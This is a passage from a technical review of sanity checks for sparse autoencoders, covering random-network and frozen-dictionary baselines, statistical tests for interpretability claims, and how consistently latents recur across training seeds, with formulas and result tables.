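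The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at once. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. The Llama model then took a test called fuzzing, in which it used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correctly marked passage above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

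On the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores across the layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. They fell in the deeper layers of the models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, whether or not the network was trained, but showed no overall decline in the model with one billion. Heap and colleagues say that the random versions scored relatively low on the smallest model, although they also describe the curves there as similar. The gap between the trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

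A second scoring method, in which the language model had to identify which passages contained activating tokens, gave similar results. So did explained variance, on which the random versions were broadly closer to the trained model than to the control. One common measure is how much of a model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations. It can't be used for this comparison because a random network predicts badly with or without the replacement.

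Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the two models tested. The auto-interpretability score also depended little on the dictionary. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and four latents active at once, explained much less variance, but their auto-interpretability scores stayed about the same.

### Why random networks give readable latents

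The control scored at chance even though its weights were trained, while the untrained random networks scored well. In all the high-scoring networks, a given word always entered as the same vector. The score seems to depend much more on that consistency than on training.

Text is also sparse before a network processes it, since any passage contains only a few of the words in the language. Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show why random layers might preserve this. Suppose the input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of features that are mostly zero, $D$ gives each feature a direction, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is noise. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights gives

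$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The list $\mathbf{z}$ has not changed. Each feature has a new direction, and an SAE can look for that direction instead.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with ReLU units. In the first test, they compressed three sparse features into two dimensions. The inputs lay along separate arms, one for each feature, and so did the outputs, with fewer points in between. The second test compressed 512 features, about five of them active at once, into 256 dimensions and used Gaussian noise for comparison. SAEs reconstructed the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after both passed through a random network. Random layers may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues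 leave open which effect explains the language-model results. Either way, a good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence that training put features into superposition.

A random network retains information about the words in its input, and some latents respond to a word regardless of its meaning. In Pythia-6.9B with its initial weights, one latent was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Another responded to "papers", whether the word meant abrasive papers, essays or a driver's documents. In a re-randomised version of the model, a latent responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". A language model can easily predict when such a latent is active if it is given the word.

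A latent can score high even when part of its description is wrong. One latent in the first SAE of the trained 6.9B model had the description "Prefixes or words starting with 'Re' often indicating repetition, return, or renewal". Its example passages contained names such as Kreep, Kreiger and Kregen, which have nothing to do with renewal, but its AUROC was 0.96.

### Measuring the spread over tokens

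Because so many of these latents respond to single words, Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Taking the passages that activate a latent most strongly, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activity that falls on token *t*. The token-distribution entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

It is zero if all the activity falls on one token, and it rises as the activity spreads over more of them.

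In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more general properties. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not increase comparably. Entropy therefore differed between trained and random networks in a way that the average auto-interpretability score did not.

Latents in the control also had high entropy, but they responded to assortments of unrelated words, so entropy has to be read together with AUROC. Heap and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other for individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. In the random networks, latents that responded to more varied tokens generally had lower AUROCs. Only the trained model had latents that were high on both measures. One of these, from layer 20, responded to the surnames of people in film, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and had an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC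 of 0.90. Five control latents had similar entropies, from 0.56 to 0.61, but AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.57.

Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and entropy measures abstraction only indirectly. A learned feature can activate on only one token. Bricken and colleagues give the example of "die", which is an article in German and a verb in English. A latent for the German word would have an entropy near zero, although the network must use context to tell the two apart. A single-token latent may also split in a larger dictionary, as a latent for " P" at the start of a word did in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. The new latents responded to "P" in different contexts and had different effects on the output. Low entropy therefore does not show whether training contributed to a latent.

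### Two experiments where training made a difference

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the individual weights but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone could produce.

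This result conflicts less with the Pythia experiments than it seems to, because both found single-token latents in random networks and more complex ones only after training. Bricken and colleagues read the latents and noticed that the complex ones were missing. An average score would not show this, because a latent for "file" counts as much as one for a subtler property. Model size may also matter. Heap and colleagues say that auto-interpretability scores differed between the random and trained one-layer models, which fits the larger gap they saw in their own smallest model.

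The second contrary result comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which studied networks trained on written records of chess and Othello games. The records list only the moves, so a network has to work out the board position. The researchers could therefore look for specific properties of the position, such as "there is a knight on f3". In chess, piece positions alone provide 768 of these properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

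Their coverage score takes each property *g* in the list *G* and finds the latent that detects it best:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{t}\,\max_i\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g)$$

Here latent *i* is active under $\phi_{i,t}$ when its activation exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum, and $F_1$ is the same detection score as in the spelling experiments. A second score tests whether the latents can reconstruct the board. Karvonen and colleagues selected latents that were right at least 95% of the time on 1,000 games and used them to predict positions in another 1,000.

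According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs extracted meaningful structure from trained chess networks considerably better than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from text here because of the data. A word for a rare concept is itself rare, so the sparse structure of text corresponds to meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork may not be rare. The difference could also come from the scores. Auto-interpretability gives a high score to any pattern that a language model can describe, but coverage requires latents for properties chosen in advance, many of which depend on a whole sequence of moves. The text and chess experiments differ in both data and scores, so they can't show which matters more. Coverage also needs a list of correct answers, which doesn't exist for ordinary text.

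### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that comparisons like these should be routine because an explanation of a network is an estimate. A researcher infers a circuit or a set of latents from a limited number of activations on a limited set of inputs, much as a statistician infers a quantity from a sample. Researchers should therefore state what they are estimating, how uncertain the estimate is, and which alternative explanations the evidence rules out.

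One such alternative is that random computation would have produced the same result. To test it, researchers choose a measure of success *T*, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis on *B* random networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_b$ is the result for random network *b* and $T_{\text{obs}}$ the result for the trained one. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

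The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after a random network processes them.

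The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they differed from the random layers by a statistically clear margin. Training therefore added spatial information in the layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

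These experiments all use probes, which take little compute to train. SAEs take more because each random network needs its own SAE. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each version of Pythia-6.9B, so 20 random networks would take roughly 1,400 hours. With only one random network, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Their experiments show that trained and random networks can have very similar scores, but a formal test of a small difference in a large model would need many more runs.

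*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in interpretability methods so far, including random baselines and limits on the capacity of probes, are statistical remedies. This is its response to researchers who may prefer to wait for better methods. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. It also calls beating a random network a low bar, since several incompatible explanations of the same model might all do so.

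### What a match shows about a latent

If trained and random networks have the same average score, that score is not evidence of learning, but the latents behind it may still differ. Suppose 60 of 100 latents from a trained network respond to single words and have an AUROC of 0.95, while the other 40 respond to broader concepts and score 0.70. The average is 0.85. A random network with 80 single-word latents at 0.95 and 20 meaningless ones at 0.45 has the same average, but it would be a mistake to discard the trained network's 40 broader latents because of that match. A sample of 100 could also easily miss an uncommon kind of latent, since the SAE for Pythia-6.9B has more than 200,000 latents.

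Heap and colleagues likewise don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. They note that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE might describe correctly. The "trainers" latent accurately describes something in an untrained network. A similar latent in a trained network is a phantom feature only if someone reports it as something the model learned.

Researchers need a separate comparison for each latent they want to check. The team with the "deception" latent could repeat its search on a random version of the chat model, using the same transcripts. If a latent in the new dictionary separates lies from honest answers equally well, the separation is not evidence of learning. The team could also look in the new dictionary for the latent whose activity correlates most closely with that of latent 4,117 over a large body of text. Bricken and colleagues used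 this measure to match latents between two trained models. If neither search finds a counterpart, training probably contributed something to the latent.

### Choosing the random network

"Untrained" can mean several things, and each version keeps different parts of the trained network. The table includes two more options from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers report which version they used.

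| Version | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The architecture and the starting scale of the weights | Does the result require training? |
| New random weights throughout | The architecture and the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Does the result require more than weights of the trained size? |
| Shuffled weights | The exact values in each matrix | Does the result depend on how training arranged the weights? |
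| New random weights with trained embeddings | What training stored in the token vectors | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers reset | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Partly trained model | What the model had learned by that point | When in training does the result appear? |
| New random vector for every token | The trained weights | Does the score fall when words have no consistent representation? |

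The controls in the first two rows can produce different results. In the Pythia experiments, the networks with initial weights resembled the trained models less than the re-randomised ones did, especially in the total activity of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. A difference between the trained and initial networks might therefore reflect only the scale of the weights, which the re-randomised network controls for.

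Keeping the trained embeddings makes the comparison stricter for a claim about the layers, but it can mislead if the claim is about training as a whole. In the place-name experiment, the random networks did well partly because their embeddings contained learned geography. Testing random networks with both trained and random embeddings helps locate the source of a result. If the result appears only with the trained embeddings, the learned information is probably in the embeddings.

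*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations. These are useful for testing claims about particular neurons or a fixed dictionary. But a rotation preserves every length and angle, so a new SAE trained on the rotated activations could find the same structure in new directions. Researchers test what the SAE's own training contributes by keeping the trained network and randomising parts of the dictionary.

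## Does a trained dictionary do better than one with random parts?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with partly random ones. They also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known true features.

### Known features in 100 dimensions

For the synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, in varying strengths. In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, which was closer to a real language model, some features appeared in about 6% of activations and others in three per million.

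The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, the correct values for this data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Such a match would very rarely happen by chance, because the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a similarity of only about 0.33.

| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
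|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* | 99.9% | 43% |
| Batch top-*k* | 0.1% (3 features) | 9% (297 features) |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent | 0.1% (3 features) | 7% (225 features) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% (1 feature) | 7 to 9% |

When the features were equally frequent, the batch top-*k* and JumpReLU SAEs each explained 67% of the variance while finding three features. When the frequencies were long-tailed, those two and the Matryoshka SAE explained about 71%, and they mainly found the most common features.

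The task is hard because the feature directions overlap. If every active feature had a strength of 1 and an encoder simply measured the activation along each feature's direction, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would look at least as strong as a typical active one. Still, the data contained enough information to find nearly all the directions, since the top-*k* SAE did so when the frequencies were equal. It differs from the batch top-*k* SAE only in applying its limit to each input separately. Korznikov and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that this simpler rule is more stable, but they don't test that explanation.

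The first version of the paper reported the 9% figure for SAEs in general and concluded that they fail at their core task. The ICML 2026 abstract limits the finding to three of four designs and concludes only that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery. This narrower claim fits the results better and has some theoretical support. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* derives a closed-form solution for SAEs and finds that they can't fully recover the true features except in extreme cases.

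Korznikov and colleagues doubt that more realistic data would help, because the synthetic features occurred independently and correlations in real text make an SAE more likely to merge or absorb features. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and the top-*k* SAE again did best.

Recovery can be low even when latents are active on nearly the right inputs. A commenter on the forum post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* noticed that some SAEs trained on synthetic data had latents that were active at nearly the right times but had directions that were clearly off. Those SAEs were deliberately narrower than the synthetic model, so hedging may have tilted the directions. Such a latent could serve as a detector but would be less reliable for steering.

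### Three partly random dictionaries

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues checked whether training improves the standard scores. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text. They then trained three baselines with the same data and settings:

- The Frozen Decoder gives each latent a random direction to write and never changes it. The encoder, which determines when the latent is active, trains as usual.
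- The Frozen Encoder gives each latent a random direction to read. Training sets only the latent's threshold and the direction it writes.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions to write and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Its encoder also trains as usual.

None of the three is entirely random. In the main experiments, Korznikov and colleagues drew the Frozen Decoder's fixed directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so even these directions contain some information about the model. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, the Frozen Decoder's explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

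They compared the dictionaries on four measures, including explained variance, an auto-interpretability score and sparse probing. For the auto-interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents and then judged from the description which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. For sparse probing, they picked the latent whose average activity differed most between texts with and without a property, such as positive sentiment, and used it to classify texts. They repeated this using five latents instead of one.

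The fourth measure was RAVEL, a benchmark for targeted edits. For example, the researchers take the latents active on the word "Paris" and overwrite some of their values with values from "Tokyo". They train a mask to choose which latents to overwrite. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes a sentence about the language of Parisians with "French". The score is

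$$\text{RAVEL} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}}{2}$$

where Cause is how often the intended attribute changes and Isolation is how often the other attributes stay the same.

These are the results for batch top-*k* SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
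| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | Shown only in a graph | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The JumpReLU results were similar, except that the Frozen Encoder reached an explained variance of 0.61.

### Which baseline matches the trained SAE?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports in its abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from two different baselines, the Soft-Frozen Decoder for interpretability and editing and the Frozen Decoder for probing. On reconstruction, only the Soft-Frozen Decoder came near the trained SAE's explained variance. The claim of a match therefore rests mostly on the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is the baseline with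 the most freedom to learn.

The raw RAVEL scores make the dictionaries look more similar than they are, because an edit that does nothing already scores 0.5. It never changes the intended attribute and always preserves the others. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.23, but the Frozen Encoder scored 0.14 above it and the Frozen Decoder only 0.05.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from other layers and models. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the trained ones. Even the trained dictionaries barely improved on doing nothing, so a tie is weak evidence about either dictionary. One Llama baseline failed to train. It explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet its RAVEL score was 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE.

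Probing results are more mixed. On layer 12, the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline was small with one latent and larger with five. On layer 19, the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 with one latent, while the best baseline scored 0.74. The small gap on layer 12 doesn't seem to come from a ceiling on the score, because *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes an encoder change that raised the one-latent probing score from 0.67 to about 0.81 without changing reconstruction quality.

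Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' probing scores to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. This is a good explanation for the Frozen Encoder, because its latents have random encoder directions, but a weaker one for the two baselines with trained encoders.

The trained encoders also matter for auto-interpretability, because that score depends only on when a latent is active, not on what it writes. A baseline with a trained encoder therefore can't show how well random activity would score, but the Frozen Encoder can. Training made a clear difference on this measure. The trained SAE averaged 0.90, while about 70% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored no higher than 0.7.

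Even so, some latents with random reading directions were easy to label. Korznikov and colleagues found that the baselines' best-scoring latents included ones for sports teams, expressions of kindness, and future deadlines. This is likely because the model gives similar activations to similar texts, so the passages that score highest along an arbitrary direction may share a subject. The label would then describe something the model learned, but that would not make the direction one of the model's own features.

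The absence of a significance mark is not evidence that two dictionaries perform equally well. For Llama, Korznikov and colleagues marked the fully frozen baselines, but not the Soft-Frozen Decoder, as significantly different from the trained SAE on editing. They marked no differences on five-latent probing, even for the failed baseline, which scored 0.50 against the trained SAE's 0.88.

### How random is the Soft-Frozen Decoder?

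A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds like a tight limit, but it allows a direction to turn by about 37°. Suppose a latent starts at the random direction **r**, and the model has a feature **f** perpendicular to it, both of length one. Training can move the latent to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

This direction also has length one. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the starting point and 0.6 with the feature. The latent began with no alignment to the feature, and two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so at 0.6 the latent has learned a good deal.

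A latent that starts closer can do slightly better. The nearest of 73,728 random starting points typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a given feature, and training could raise that to about 0.67. Latents can also share a feature. If *k* latents each learn as much of **f** as they can, have perpendicular starting directions and are equally active, their sum has a cosine similarity with **f** of

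$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/k}}$$

This is 0.73 for two latents and 0.86 for five, because the random parts partly cancel. With 32 latents per dimension, the dictionary has room for such combinations. We don't know whether the Soft-Frozen SAEs used them, but doing so would help explain how constrained directions could reconstruct activations so well.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the Soft-Frozen Decoder can't have learned the model's features. They calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This shows that no latent could point exactly at such a feature, but it doesn't rule out partial alignment. The paper therefore understates what this baseline can learn when it calls the adjustments "vanishingly small".

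The baseline is motivated by "lazy training", in which an SAE lowers its loss mainly through small adjustments to its random starting values. After 5% of its training, most of one JumpReLU SAE's directions were still close to where they started, but its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. At 10%, many directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starting points, and a typical direction had already moved about as far as the Soft-Frozen Decoder allows. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* also finds that reconstruction converges before SAEs become reproducible, so a plateau in explained variance doesn't show that the directions have settled.

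The baseline does support the narrower conclusion that a dictionary can come close to a trained one on explained variance and auto-interpretability, and equal it on RAVEL, even when none of its latents can point accurately at an arbitrary feature. Good scores on these metrics therefore don't show that a latent's direction is accurate. In the example above, **r** accounts for 64% of the squared length of **d**, so a researcher who steered with this latent would mostly be adding a random direction to the model's activations.

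### Later comparisons with random dictionaries

No one seems to have published a detailed rebuttal, but other researchers have compared SAEs with simpler controls that use a completely untrained dictionary. Their results depend heavily on the task and the score.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials, built its control by multiplying the activations by a random matrix and keeping the 24 largest results for each token. On one measure of interpretability, the SAE's latents scored 46% and the random directions 20%. Another measure could not separate them properly because it rewarded neurons and random directions for being active on almost any text. The researchers exposed this problem by scoring each one on passages written for a different label. Accuracy was still 36 to 66% for neurons and random directions, compared with 2 to 4% for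 the SAE's latents.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. On matching tasks with computer programs, the SAE's advantage was 0.16 for C++, 0.06 for Java, between 0.01 and 0.02 for Python, JavaScript and PHP, and zero for C#. An SAE can therefore outperform a random dictionary on one programming language but not on another, and an average over the languages would hide this.

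Some metrics even score an untrained dictionary higher than a trained one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested metrics on two collections of labelled images, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained top-*k* SAE and with random activations. One metric, CKNNA, scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. The paper's own matching scores fell sharply for both controls, as they should, but the people who developed those scores also ran the test. Together with the RAVEL results, this suggests that researchers should test a metric on a control before using it to judge an SAE.

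### What a gap or a tie shows

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* now includes a short protocol for new SAE designs. Developers train all three baselines on the same data as the new SAE, score all four on the metrics they plan to cite, repeat the runs with different random seeds where possible, and report each metric separately instead of giving one verdict. Each SAE in the paper took about 12 hours to train on a single high-end GPU, so one set of baselines adds about 36 hours. The protocol doesn't yet cover transcoders, and how to choose a random baseline for them is still an open problem.

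Each baseline removes a different part of the learning, so a tie has a different meaning for each:

| Result on a metric that can register improvement | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The trained SAE ties with the Frozen Encoder | The score is not evidence that the SAE learned when its latents should be active |
| It ties with the Frozen Decoder | The score is not evidence that the SAE learned what its latents should write |
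| It ties with the Soft-Frozen Decoder | The score does not require accurate directions |
| It beats all three | Training the whole SAE improved what the metric measures |

A trained dictionary may be correct even if it only ties with one that has random parts. The top-*k* SAE recovered nearly all the synthetic features when they were equally common, but on real activations its frozen versions scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the SAE succeeded on the synthetic data only because that data was simplified. The results are also compatible with the SAE having recovered real features in the language model that the scores did not detect.

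Beating a random baseline shows that training helped with the measured task, but the extra performance could still come from latents that merge or absorb features. The trained SAE's clearest advantage over the fully frozen baselines is in explained variance, which wrong directions can also raise when L0 is too low.

The team with the "deception" latent could train a Frozen Encoder with the same 16,384 latents on the chat model's activations, then search it for the latent that best separates lies from honest answers. The team has to compare the best latent from each dictionary, because latent 4,117 also came from a search through thousands. If the random dictionary's best latent does equally well on new transcripts, the separation is not evidence that the SAE has isolated a feature for deception. The chat model may still represent deception, since a random direction can pick up part of a real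 signal. If latent 4,117 does much better, the SAE has learned a more useful direction for detecting lies, though that direction may still merge two features.

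## Does the feature come back when the dictionary is trained again?

Even if an SAE beats every random baseline, its latents might depend on the random weights it started from. To test this, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then count how many latents in one dictionary have a counterpart in another.

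An early forum post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, speculated from a similar comparison that latents which recur across dictionaries are the "real" features and that the others are dead units or noise. Later experiments partly support this, with exceptions among both the recurring latents and the others.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. The simplest way to pair them is to match each latent to its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, but several latents may then share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

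Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm returns the second pairing.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the average similarity after this step as a standard measure of consistency. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of *n* latents, with directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$, it is

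$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle \mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j\rangle|}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}_j\rVert}$$

where *M* ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Two identical dictionaries score 1, whatever the order of their latents. Because of the absolute value, two opposite directions also count as a perfect match, although an SAE's activities can't be negative and such latents would have opposite effects.

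PW-MCC is an average, so a score of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a partner at 0.80, or that four fifths have one at 0.95 and the rest have one at 0.20. Many researchers therefore report the share of latents with a partner above a threshold, usually 0.7.

A match that close is unlikely to arise by chance. The best of *n* random directions in *d* dimensions has a similarity of roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$ with a given direction, which is about 0.10 for the random directions in the Gemma-2-2B baselines. Real activations are unevenly spread, which raises this chance level. In one SAE with 2,048-dimensional directions, a commenter found that the similarities between latents had about four times the variance expected of random directions. That would roughly double the chance level, leaving it far below 0.7.

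Chance raises the score much more in a space with few dimensions. Song and colleagues' first synthetic test had 16 features in eight dimensions, where a random dictionary of 16 latents would score roughly 0.6 against the true features.

A threshold of 0.7 is also loose because it allows an angle of about 46°, so two latents could each match a third and still be perpendicular to each other. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. In top-*k* SAEs on Pythia-70M, the median correlation between stable latents and their best matches was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for their second-best matches.

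Matched latents may still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared the effects of matched latents on the output of vision models. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed this comparison, depending on the model and layer. No pair passed when one of its latents came from an SAE with a random decoder.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two top-*k* SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents qualified. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30%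 did.

The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the mismatch, because allowing more active latents tends to reduce absorption, yet it lowered the overlap. On GPT-2, SAEs with an activity penalty overlapped more than top-*k* SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-*k* SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent returned. Most latents returned in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. They also compared SAE designs, all with 16,384 latents:

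| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-*k* | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-*k* | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Batch top-*k* | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The design with the fewest unstable latents also reconstructed the activations worst, so choosing an SAE by explained variance alone would tend to give a less repeatable one. More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but in the main top-*k* setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

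Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SAE designs. On Pythia-160M, top-*k* and batch top-*k* SAEs were the most consistent, with a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for top-*k*. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because PW-MCC averages over every latent, and many latents in their SAEs with an activity penalty were rarely active and matched poorly. They also chose each design's settings to maximise PW-MCC, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs at similar sparsity. Nobody seems to have run both analyses on the same SAEs, so it is unclear which designs are most consistent.

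### Does consistency indicate recovery?

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most *k* dictionary directions, and no two different sums of that kind give the same activation. Then, with enough suitable examples, any two dictionaries that reconstruct all of them perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents.

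The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. It also relies on a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples. That is 940,800 examples for a dictionary of 16 latents with three active, and far more than any dataset contains for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The theorem explains how agreement could arise but doesn't guarantee it in practice.

In the 16-feature test, top-*k* SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and SAEs with an activity penalty scored 0.63, which is close to chance. The PW-MCC between runs tracked these scores during training and ended near the same values, so in this setting consistency between runs was a good substitute for comparison with the true features.

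The recovery score and PW-MCC diverged when the number of latents didn't match the number of true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, where several latents fit one feature about equally well and different runs learn different ones. The recovery score also counts only the 80 best-matched latents, while PW-MCC counts all 160. With 80 latents for 800 features, the recovery score fell to 0.75 and PW-MCC to 0.60.

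On Pythia-160M, latents with closer matches also had more similar explanations. A language model rated the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10, using 20 pairs from each range of cosine similarity. Pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7. Latents that were active more often also had closer matches, with an average of 0.96 for the most active and 0.51 for the rarest, which were active on fewer than three tokens in a million.

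### What changes in a larger dictionary

Retraining with more latents could add features that the smaller dictionary missed or split those it already had. Leask and colleagues devised an experiment for each possibility.

In the first, called stitching, they moved latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768. A latent that adds missing information should improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, while one that duplicates existing content should make it worse, because the SAE then adds that content twice. Latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, and those with closer matches tended to make it worse.

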